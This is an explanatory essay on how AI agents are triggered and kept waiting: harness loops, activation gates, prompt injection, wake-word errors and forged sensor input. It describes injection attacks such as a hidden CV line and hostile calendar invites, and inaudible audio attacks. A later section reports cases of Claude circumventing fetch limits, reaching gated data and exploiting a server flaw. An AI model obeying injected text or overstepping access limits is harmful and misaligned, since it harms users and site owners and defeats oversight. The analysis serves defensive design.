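# Making language models wait for user or sensor input before they act

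## How a language model acts, and how it can be made to wait

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a likely continuation. It runs only when other software calls it, and by itself it can only produce text. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a mailbox or a web browser, and run in a loop so that its output causes actions. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that calls it, carries out the actions specified in its output, and determines when to call it again.

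Many agents spend most of the day idle, such as a coding assistant waiting for its user to type or a monitoring agent waiting for an alert. The input that ends the idle period is a *trigger*, and everything the agent does from then until it is idle again is a *run*. The harness keeps an agent waiting by not calling the model until a trigger arrives, so the model itself doesn't need to be able to wait. The hard part is deciding what counts as a trigger and how to handle the text it passes to the model, which an outsider may have written.

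### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a typical loop, the one inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, facts about the working environment and the user's message. The server breaks this text into tokens (numbers that stand for words or parts of words), the model generates further tokens, and the server turns those back into text. The result is either a message for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a certain command and report the output. The harness, not the model, runs the command, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user.

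Codex keeps its requests stateless, so every call resends the full history. An agent that appears to work steadily for an hour is a series of separate computations over a growing text. Each model has a *context window*, a maximum number of tokens per call, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long.

*How the agent loop works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, follows one small job through the loop. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first outputs a command to run the tests, and three fail. It then requests to read two files. Next, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it reports the fix in plain text, which ends the loop. This one instruction led to four rounds, and Bolin notes that a single turn of conversation could involve hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's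 software sets no default limit on rounds or spending, so unless the developer adds one, the run lasts until the model produces a reply without a tool call.

GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents its Copilot command-line agent, describes the harness as "purely mechanical": the model requests tools, the harness runs them and calls the model again, and the model's output determines when the loop stops. This is accurate for ordinary chat, but in autopilot mode the harness also checks whether the model has called a special tool that marks the task as complete. If the loop ends without that call, the harness inserts its own message in the user's place, telling the model to continue, and restarts the loop.

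### The states of an agent

An agent can be treated as a state machine, which is always in one of a few named states and moves between them in fixed ways. While the agent is *idle*, the harness makes no calls to the model. When an input arrives, the agent becomes *triggered*, meaning the harness has received the input but not yet passed it on. An *activation gate*, a check outside the model, then examines the input. If the input passes, the agent becomes *checked*, and then *running* when the harness starts the loop. If the model outputs a tool call that needs a person's permission, the agent moves to *awaiting approval* and returns to *running* once the person has answered. A reply with no tool call returns the agent to *idle*.

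*AgentPanel* (2026) describes a working example, a web forum where AI agents take part in discussions of scientific questions. A new question, answer or reply can trigger an agent, and so can the agent's own timer. A lifecycle manager then checks the agent's status, schedule and remaining interaction quota. The platform assembles the context and calls the model only after these checks. The model may still output that no useful action is warranted.

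Commercial services have similar states. Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes three reasons that an idle session can report. If the agent ended its turn normally, a new user message restarts it. If a tool call is pending, the developer's software must supply the result or the permission. If the session has used up its budget, someone must raise or remove the budget, because no message will restart the session. OpenAI's equivalent has separate states for sessions that need action and sessions that have failed. OpenAI's *Session webhooks* warns that idle means ready for more input and doesn't show that the last turn succeeded.

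The harness carries out every transition, but the model's output has some bearing on most of them.

| Transition | What the harness controls | What the model can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Idle to triggered | Which inputs it listens for | Actions in earlier runs may create events that later serve as triggers |
| Triggered to checked to running | The rules of the activation gate | Nothing directly, if the gate is ordinary code |
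| Running to awaiting approval | Which tool calls need permission | Which tool calls it outputs |
| Awaiting approval to running | Holding the call until an answer arrives | Any explanation the person reads before answering |
| Running to idle | Limits on rounds and spending; a user's interruption | Producing a reply with no tool call |

The top row is possible even though an idle model computes nothing, because one agent's run can trigger another's. In *AgentPanel*, a successful action, such as posting an answer, can emit a new event that activates other eligible agents with no person in between.

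### How software waits

The simplest way to make a language model wait is to end the chat turn. The harness shows the model's message and waits for the user to reply. It then adds the reply to the history and calls the model again.

An agent without a user at the keyboard needs an *event handler*, a small program that listens at a network address and starts work when a notice arrives. OpenAI gives a sample handler for notices about its own agent sessions. The handler first rejects any request whose cryptographic signature is invalid. It then reads the event type and, if the session has gone idle, fetches the session's current record. Listening requires no model computation, and a developer can put any activation gate between the notice and the first call to a model.

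Waiting in the middle of a job takes more work because the program must keep the run's history until the input arrives. *Human in the Loop*, from the agent-building framework LlamaIndex, describes one way to do this. A step in the workflow emits an event to signal that it needs human input. The developer's program saves the workflow's context to a database under an identifying label and cancels the live run. When the person responds, perhaps through a web form that a different process handles, the program loads the context, starts a new run from it and delivers the response. Developers can easily forget the cancellation, and without it the original run stays in memory, waiting for a response that only the new run receives.

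LangChain's *Interrupts* documents the same idea in another framework, LangGraph, which saves the state and then waits indefinitely. The developer has to resume with the same thread identifier, because a new one starts an empty thread. The step that contained the pause then restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again, and an email sent by that code would be sent twice.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how a run pauses when a tool call needs permission. The run stops before the call executes and returns its state with a list of pending approvals. The developer can convert the state to text, store it and shut the server down until someone decides. The stored state is worth protecting because it holds the application's own data and can hold standing approvals ("always allow this tool") that take effect when the run resumes. Anyone who can edit the stored state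 could presumably edit those approvals too.

### Four kinds of trigger

Triggers come in four kinds. The most familiar is a *user message*, such as a request to move a dentist's appointment. A *software event* is a notice from another program. For example, when a developer opens a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), an agent reviews it and leaves comments. A *timer* starts a run at a set time. An agent might run every weeknight to label the bug reports that have come in since its last run. A *sensor reading* comes from a device that measures something physical. If a leak detector under a washing machine detects water, a household agent alerts the owner.

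The software-event and timer examples come from Anthropic's documentation for scheduled tasks, where a single task can have several triggers. Agents with timers can seem to run all the time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an "always-on" agent by the state it keeps from earlier interactions, whether or not it runs continuously. An agent on a nightly timer fits that definition, though it is idle for nearly the whole day.

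Unlike the other three, a timer brings no outside content with it, but the run it starts soon fetches some. The weeknight agent, for example, reads bug reports, which anyone can write on a public project.

### What a trigger establishes

Whether a real event occurred, who caused it, and who wrote its content are separate questions. A trigger can settle one and leave the others open, and much insecure design comes from treating them as a single question.

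Suppose the agent that reviews pull requests receives a notice with a valid signature, which shows that it came from the code-hosting service. Then the pull request exists, and the service can identify the account that opened it. But the account may belong to a stranger, who may have written the description and code or copied them from someone else, and the signature doesn't show whether any of it is honest. Similarly, a mail server's record that an email arrived can be correct even if the sender's name is false and half the text is quoted from someone else.

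Anthropic's scheduled tasks are designed to distinguish saved prompts from live user input and from text sent by outside software. When a trigger fires, the agent receives a prompt that the account's owner saved earlier. The trigger shows only that an authorized session on the account stored that prompt. Because the prompt is not live input, it cannot serve as consent to anything the agent does during the run. Outside software with a secret token can also start a task over the network and may include text. The harness wraps this text in a block labelled as untrusted data, with an instruction that the model should not follow instructions inside it unless the saved prompt says to. Anyone who holds the token can send text, and tokens can leak. Even a genuine caller may be an alerting system that passes on an error message containing text from almost any source.

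A harness that knows who wrote a message may still not know what that person is allowed to authorize. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email whose sender requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Even if the email is real and the sender is an employee, nothing in the message can show whether the department head gave that approval. If the harness discards every such claim, it also discards the true ones, and the agent is then not much use for processing refunds.

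### Prompt injection

A trigger's *payload* is the content it brings into the model's context. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. It is *direct* when the attacker enters the text as a user, and *indirect* when the text is in content that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a bug report. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiting system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system can still attack it by hiding a line in a CV that tells the model to approve the CV for interview.

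Databases once had a problem that looks similar, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database executed them. Programmers can now prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets a form's content as a command. David C argues that no such fix may ever exist for language models, because a model doesn't treat instructions and data separately and only predicts the next token from the text so far. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers on these attacks and defences, also attributes the weakness to this lack of separation, since the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls share one context with only textual separators between them.

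Developers use markers in the text to label the system's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools, and they train models to give these different weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each label in turn and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the labels' effect. They then applied it to a short conversation in one small open model, where the style of the writing affected the results far more than the labels did. Passages of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when they marked the entire conversation as user text.

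Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues also report that ordinary injections almost always failed against most of the models in another of their agent tests, so training does provide some protection. They attribute this resistance largely to models having learned known attacks, which would leave them vulnerable to unfamiliar ones.

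Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, approach the question mathematically. Suppose an ideal observer sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted source, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

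where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie. It is 1 if the two never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At a TV of 0.9 the best observer still errs 5% of the time. For single words some overlap is certain, since "the" has the same initial representation whoever wrote it. For the later, context-dependent representations that actually drive a model's actions, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not derive it. The assumption looks reasonable in light of the role-confusion experiments, but it carries much of the weight, and the formula gives no indication of how large the error is in any real model.

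In practice, then, models separate instructions from data unreliably, and how often they fail varies with the model and the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classes most current methods of separation as best-effort heuristics and leaves open whether full separation is possible. The impossibility result of Pant and colleagues explicitly exempts systems in which a mechanism outside the model, which can be part of the harness, authorizes tool calls without being directly controlled by the model's internal states.

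## What a waiting state limits and what it leaves open

If a model can't reliably tell instructions from data, one response is to let it run only when its user asks for something. The argument that this restricts the agent's autonomy starts from the premise that an idle agent computes nothing, so it can't send an email, delete a file or work out a plan. If only a user's message can start a run, a person chooses when each run starts and has some purpose in mind. People also send a limited number of messages a day, so an agent that waits for them should do much less on its own than one that timers or software events wake around the clock.

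Most of this argument is right. While the agent is idle, the restriction is complete, however the model was trained. But the last step is weak, because it infers little activity from few runs.

### Activations and steps

Tool calls are a convenient unit for an agent's activity, since each one is an action that the harness carries out. Over a day,

A = N × S

where A is the number of tool calls, N is the number of activations (how many times a trigger starts a run) and S is the average number of steps per run, counting each tool call as a step. The activation gate bounds N. By the time of the first tool call its work is over, and it has no effect on S. A gate that allows ten runs a day therefore puts a ceiling on A only if something else puts a ceiling on the length of a run.

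Making an agent wait for user input limits how often it starts, but not how long each run lasts. Suppose a user sends ten messages a day and each leads to 20 tool calls, for a total of 200. If a timer woke the same agent every 30 minutes instead, it would run 48 times a day and make 960 calls at 20 calls each, so waiting for the user cuts activity by almost 80%. But a single message asking the agent to rewrite an old program in another language might start a run of 2,000 steps.

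| Arrangement | Runs per day (N) | Calls per run (S) | Calls per day (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten user messages | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Timer every 30 minutes | 48 | 20 | 960 |
| One user message, long task | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The single message leads to more activity than the other two arrangements combined. To cap S without anyone watching and regardless of what the model produces, the developer has to limit rounds or spending.

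### How long agents work on one instruction

How realistic the 2,000-step run is depends on how people use agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence, from interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It measured how long the agent worked on each turn before it finished, stopped to ask the user a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns changed much more. From late September 2025 to early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the duration that one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

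Ten median turns add up to seven and a half minutes of work, and one turn at the 99.9th percentile lasts six times as long as all ten. The example's long run of 2,000 tool calls would take nearly three hours if each call took five seconds, including the model's computation. For the great majority of turns in the study, waiting for the user kept activity low. But the study covers one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, and the data are almost a year old. Duration can also understate the number of steps, because an agent may start several helper agents (subagents) that work in parallel.

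The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that it came not only from better models but also from users learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks. Among the company's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, users' habits were keeping most runs short, and those habits can change even if the gate stays the same.

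METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how large a task a model can complete. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has a given chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers estimate how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to do it. They then run the model six times on each task and fit a logistic curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. The horizon is closer to a measure of how much work one instruction can set off than of how long the model runs.

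That amount has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

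If the work that each message can start doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. A gate that lets through ten messages a day would then allow ten times as much work by the end of the year, without letting through any more messages.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Growth also varies by kind of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

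Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do in real work, because they favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. At 80% reliability, an extrapolation from METR's data gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the figure from Google's, which puts the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. These horizons are short partly because they require 80% reliability. OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed, without intervention, 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

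Naam's objection matters a great deal for forecasts of AI progress, but much less for what a gate limits. An agent that fails at a four-hour task still makes tool calls until it stops, and some of them may have lasting effects, so low reliability is, if anything, a reason to worry more about long runs.

People can also start many runs at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, reports that the company's research organisation logs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent runtime for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent work for each person's eight. Popular AI rightly warns that runtime is not productivity, but runtime is the relevant measure here. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run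 checks*, puts the highest spending on coding agents at $23,000 a day for a single researcher. People direct all this work in the sense that they set the priorities and judge the results, but nobody could follow 25 hours of it step by step in a working day.

### Who keeps the initiative

The measurements suggest that autonomy depends on much more than the trigger. Anthropic uses the word to mean the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction. At the low end, the agent does only what a person explicitly requested, and at the high end, its output determines both what to do and how to do it. On this view, autonomy is a property of the whole deployment, including the product's design and the user's habits, not of the model alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), whom Anthropic cites, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer.

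Users can play very different roles even when a model must wait for their input before it acts. After typing a request, one user might approve each command, which is close to operating the agent, while another might turn on automatic approval and leave. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them were evidently still watching. They had partly shifted from operating the agent to observing it, though every turn still started with a message from them.

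Mitchell and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic also cites, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy. Anyone who accepts this has good reason to want people to start each run. A person who starts a run knows that it is happening and what it is for, and will probably notice if the result is strange. If a stranger's email starts a run at three in the morning, the owner may not find out until the next day, if at all. Having to ask also makes a person briefly consider whether the task is worth doing, which they don't do for each task under a standing instruction to handle all incoming mail.

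The argument against making models wait is that it gives people a lot of unnecessary work. Chase (2025) points out in *Introducing ambient agents* that a chat agent does nothing until its user opens a window and types, and that a user can hold only one conversation at a time. Chase proposes *ambient agents*, which listen to a stream of events and act on them, several at once if necessary. An email assistant, for instance, would start work when a message arrived, without waiting for its owner to ask. The inconvenience is real, though Chase writes for LangChain, which makes software for building such agents and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

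Chase proposes three ways for these agents to involve a person. With *notify*, the agent flags an event and takes no action, as when a contract arrives that only the owner can sign. With *question*, it asks for information it lacks, such as whether the owner wants to attend a conference. With *review*, it prepares an action and a person approves it, edits it or sends it back with comments. Chase gives outgoing email as an example of an action that developers might always put under review.

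An ambient agent gives up the formula's bound on N, and review instead limits particular actions. The assistant can send no more emails than its owner approves, however many runs there are and however long they last. If the worry is about a few known actions, this seems a better restriction than a gate on user messages because it applies to those actions directly. It does not restrict actions that the developer left off the review list. An agent could search through years of private correspondence before the owner saw a draft, and if it had an unreviewed way to send information out, reviewing emails would not stop it from sending what it found.

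Reviewing an agent's requests also takes up time that the agent was supposed to save. Chase's team first sent the requests through the chat service Slack and found that unanswered notifications piled up and were easy to lose. They then built a separate "Agent Inbox", modelled partly on customer-support software, to track requests waiting for an answer. Unlike chat agents, ambient agents can start runs without a person's attention, but that attention still limits how many runs finish.

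Mitchell and colleagues object to full autonomy, and Chase says that ambient agents need not be completely autonomous, so their positions partly overlap. The remaining dispute is whether a person must start each run or only needs to be able to refuse important actions.

Anthropic's study offers some rough evidence against judging an agent's danger by what triggers it. The researchers had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from the company's public programming interface for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks of a system's health on a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals, scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent messages, which is Chase's notify pattern, scored 7.5 and 1.7. Retrieving medical records for users who asked for them scored 3.2 for autonomy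 but 4.4 for risk. These groups come from the extremes of the data, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but they suggest that an agent answering a direct request may be able to do more harm than one that wakes itself to check a server.

Most tool calls are harmless wherever they come from. In the same sample, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would take one or two irreversible actions in the example's 200 calls, about eight in 960 and 16 in 2,000.

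### When a run departs from the request

An agent can do things that a person didn't intend, even when the person started the run for a good reason. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took such actions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. In some cases, the model got around a limit on what it could fetch or reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. In others, it submitted a sensitive form it should not have, or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers the cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

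These cases arose in tests and work that people at Anthropic had set up, so a rule that only people may start runs would presumably not have prevented them. Where the model worked around a restriction, it had met an obstacle partway through the run. If it had output a message saying that the data was out of reach, the harness would have accepted the message and the run would have ended. Instead the model output another tool call, and the activation gate had no effect on which of the two it output.

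Longer runs give more opportunities for this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each tool call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of departing from what the user wanted, independently of the others. The chance of at least one departure in A calls is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^A

which is about 2% for 200 calls, 9% for 960 and 18% for 2,000. The number of activations matters only through the total, so one run of 2,000 steps carries the same risk as a hundred runs of 20. In reality the steps of a run are not independent. A model that has worked around one restriction may be more likely to work around the next, since the earlier workaround stays in its context, and this would make departures cluster within particular runs. A hundred short runs at least give the user a hundred chances to look at a result before asking for more.

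Anthropic responded to the October cases by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. Like a sandbox, this restricts what a run can reach once it has started.

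## Microphones, cameras and sensors as triggers

A typed message has a clear beginning and end, and someone had to press a key to send it. A microphone or camera produces a continuous signal, most of which has nothing to do with the assistant. Software therefore has to work out whether anyone made a request before an activation gate can check whether the request may start a run. When the software gets this wrong, it triggers runs nobody asked for or misses genuine requests.

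### From a wake word to a run

A *wake word* is a word or phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", that people say to show that their next words are for the assistant. Apple's article on its voice trigger system describes a small neural network that runs continuously on a phone's low-power processor. For each brief slice of sound, the network estimates the probabilities of 23 states: 21 for the seven speech sounds in the trigger phrases (three each), one for silence and one for background. A second algorithm combines these estimates over many slices into a single score for the phrase. If the score is below a *threshold*, the phone discards the audio.

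If the score reaches the threshold, the phone's main processor runs a larger and more accurate network on the same audio. On a personal device, the next stage compares the voice with the owner's. A last check covers the whole utterance, including the words after the wake word, and can still cancel the activation. A question about the time sounds like a request to an assistant, but "Let's go grab lunch" suggests that the earlier stages made a mistake. An assistant built on a language model needs to call the model only after these checks, which take less computation than the model does.

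Amazon splits wake-word detection between the device and its servers. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues gained full access to the software of a first-generation Echo speaker. They found that the software gives each possible wake word a score from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.57, the speaker turns on its light and starts sending audio to Amazon. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the speaker is playing music or in a call, presumably because the wake word is then harder to pick out. Amazon's servers check for the wake word again with a more powerful recogniser, and if they don't find it, they send the speaker a command to stop. This second check can prevent a run, but it takes one or two seconds, by which time the speaker has already uploaded at least a second of sound.

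### False accepts and misses

A *false accept* occurs when the device activates although nobody said the wake word. A *miss* occurs when someone says it and the device doesn't respond. In *Personalized Hey Siri*, Apple measures misses as a fraction of genuine attempts, and false accepts as a rate per hour. It separately counts *imposter accepts*, in which the device activates because the wrong person said the right phrase.

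Raising the threshold reduces false accepts and increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. How much each error matters depends on how often people use the device. The share of activations that nobody requested is

U = FH / (FH + R(1 − m))

where F is the number of false accepts per hour of speech, H is the hours of speech near the device each day, R is the number of genuine requests a day and m is the fraction missed. Suppose a household makes ten requests a day and the device misses 5% of them, which leaves 9.5 genuine activations. If it also makes 0.1 false accepts per hour over five hours of speech, it adds half an activation a day. The total is ten, and 5% of them are unrequested. In a household that makes only two requests a day, the same device would have an unrequested share of about 21%.

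Suppose that a lower threshold halves the misses but triples the false accepts. The first household gains one successful request every four days and gets one more unrequested activation every day. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what an activation can do. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a voice-and-camera wearable whose designers chose to accept more misses, because a user can repeat the wake word, while a false accept wastes power and computation. For a device that summons help after a fall, tolerating more false accepts to reduce misses would make more sense.

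Developers often set a limit on one error rate and minimise the other. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) describes a test that uses the threshold with the fewest misses among those that produce at most 0.5 false alarms per hour on a set of practice recordings. In the ten-request household, that limit would allow 2.5 unrequested activations a day, about a fifth of all activations.

A language model can also check a trigger after it has fired. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) used one to judge activations of a commercial voice assistant from transcripts and other data. Human annotators had labelled 1,309 of the activations as unintended. The system suppressed an activation only if the model's confidence that it was unintended reached a set threshold. The table gives the results. Its middle column is based on 100 clear recordings of genuine requests.

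| Confidence needed to suppress | Genuine requests suppressed | Unintended activations let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 97% |

The unintended activations were hard cases because they had already got past the wake-word detector. Saraswat and colleagues then added a memory of past mistakes, which the system infers from users' reactions, such as saying "stop" or repeating a command. At 0.90, the memory improved both columns, to 2% and 59%. At 0.85, it mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other: the system suppressed fewer genuine requests but let through 57% of the unintended activations, up from 45%.

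### Accidental activations in practice

The best-known measurements of accidental activation were made before language models ran these assistants. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television to smart speakers and used cameras and network traffic to detect when they activated. They excluded activations where a character said the wake word. The highest rate for a single show was 0.95 activations per hour, from a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. Across all the shows, the worst devices averaged 0.40 per hour. At that rate, the ten-request household would have two accidental activations a day, or 17% of the total, though television has denser dialogue than most homes.

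Most of these activations did not recur consistently when the team repeated the experiment, as one would expect of sounds that score close to the threshold. On Apple's HomePod, a tenth of activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record a good deal of private conversation.

Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers with television, news and speech recordings. Microsoft's Cortana activated by accident for about 200 passages in 13 days of audio, and the HomePod for fewer than ten. In typical errors, speakers mistook "a city" for "Hey Siri" and "OK, cool" for "OK Google". The manufacturers' servers also accepted about half of the accidental triggers, depending on the wake word, although Microsoft's rejected nearly all of Cortana's.

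The HomePod did well in this study and badly in the other, where it averaged 0.38 activations per hour. Part of the difference may come from the methods, since Schönherr and colleagues counted only passages that triggered the speaker again in at least one of ten replays. Apple may also have changed its software. A single published rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a device will activate in someone's home.

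Manufacturers still treat the problem as unsolved. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* that Google updated its home assistant in June to better filter out accidental wake words and background speech. The possible consequences have also grown since 2020, when the main worry was unintended recording. An assistant connected to tools could also carry out a command from a television programme.

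### Models that judge whether speech is for them

Repeating a wake word before every sentence makes conversation awkward, so some developers try to do without one. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum et al., 2026) describes a program that estimates, before any transcription, whether a person is talking to the device or to someone else. It forwards the audio only if its confidence that the speech is meant for the device passes a threshold. With sound alone, 89% of the speech it forwarded was meant for the device, and it forwarded 83% of all speech meant for the device. Adding a camera raised these figures to 97% and 93%.

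The words alone are often not enough to tell whether someone is talking to the assistant. "Turn that on" could be meant for the assistant or for a relative by the light switch. What happened just before is more informative, because someone who has just received an answer from the assistant may well be following it up. When Kim and colleagues removed this recent history, the system's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.95 to 0.57. They work for a company that sells such technology, and they tested it on their own recordings, chosen to include many ambiguous remarks.

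In newer *full-duplex* speech models, which take in sound even while they speak, the same model that answers also determines when to stay silent. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of them, partly on recordings of real conversations. When the speech was irrelevant to the model, the median model correctly stayed silent in 75.4% of cases. Grok Voice did so in 98.5%, GPT-Realtime-2.1 in 93.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in 79.0%. A model can do well on this measure partly by being slow to speak, and these three began a reply within the required time on only 28% to 38% of the turns that called for one.

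Speech can also affect a model that stays silent. Dong and colleagues checked whether each model's next reply left out the information it was supposed to ignore. GPT-Realtime-2.1 failed this check in about a quarter of the cases where it had stayed silent. This is a serious security weakness, because a stranger's words could influence a later answer to the owner.

Group conversation is harder still. *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models in 2,000 synthetic conversations among three or four people. Each conversation contained one standing request for the assistant and about ten turns when it should have stayed quiet. The best model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, stayed quiet in 93% of those turns, and the worst, PersonaPlex, in 4%.

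Even at 93%, errors can add up, just as a low hourly rate of false accepts can. In the version where speakers named the assistant, MiniCPM-o responded to 1,910 of the 2,000 requests but also made nearly 1,500 unwanted interjections. Most of these came when people only mentioned the assistant or were thinking aloud. It rarely spoke when someone was addressing another person or device.

Ma and colleagues also compared requests that included the assistant's name with versions that left it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read a transcript with the speakers labelled, responded to 95% of the requests with the name and 30% of those without it. The name changed the eight speech models' response rates by at most 1.2 percentage points. These models may have relied on context to identify whom the speaker meant, or they may not have responded to the name as a signal, in which case it would not work as a wake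 word.

These models also weaken the main benefit of a waiting state, which is that an idle agent computes nothing. A full-duplex model computes continuously, and its own output determines whether it speaks. If that output can also start tool calls, the model replaces ordinary code as the activation gate, and outsiders can talk to it. A developer could keep a small detector in front of the model, or let the model speak freely and put a separate gate on its tools.

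### Forged sounds and readings

An attacker can deliberately cause the errors that television causes by accident. Schönherr and colleagues used a pronouncing dictionary to find phrases that resemble wake words, played them through a speech synthesiser, and found accidental triggers for every speaker they tested. Dubois and colleagues point out that the maker of a commercial or an online video could use such phrases to activate viewers' speakers without anyone realising it was intentional.

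The attacker may not need an audible sound. DolphinAttack (2017) carries spoken commands on ultrasound, which people can't hear, but the microphone's electronics distort the signal in a way that recreates the speech. Light Commands (2019) uses a laser whose changing brightness makes a microphone produce the same electrical signal as a voice. A more accurate wake-word detector would not stop either attack, because the signal it receives does contain the wake word.

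An attacker can wake a voice assistant simply by replaying a recording of its owner. Once the assistant is awake, other speech in the room can also enter the model's context, where it may act as a prompt injection. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2023 that instructions embedded in sounds and images can get past defences designed for text. Attackers can also avoid using the microphone by sending a calendar invitation with hostile text, which can lead an assistant to operate smart-home devices.

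An attacker can forge input from other sensors in two ways. They can report an event that never happened, such as a door opening, by sending a false message or tampering with the device's software. They can also change the physical conditions, which the sensor then reports accurately. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) models a sound sensor as a rule that reports an event whenever the sound level exceeds a threshold, whatever the source. It also models 24 device commands, such as turning on a heater, that affect the temperature, humidity, light, sound, motion or smoke that sensors measure. Someone who controls a heater could therefore trigger an agent that waits for the room to get hot.

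### Checking that an event is real

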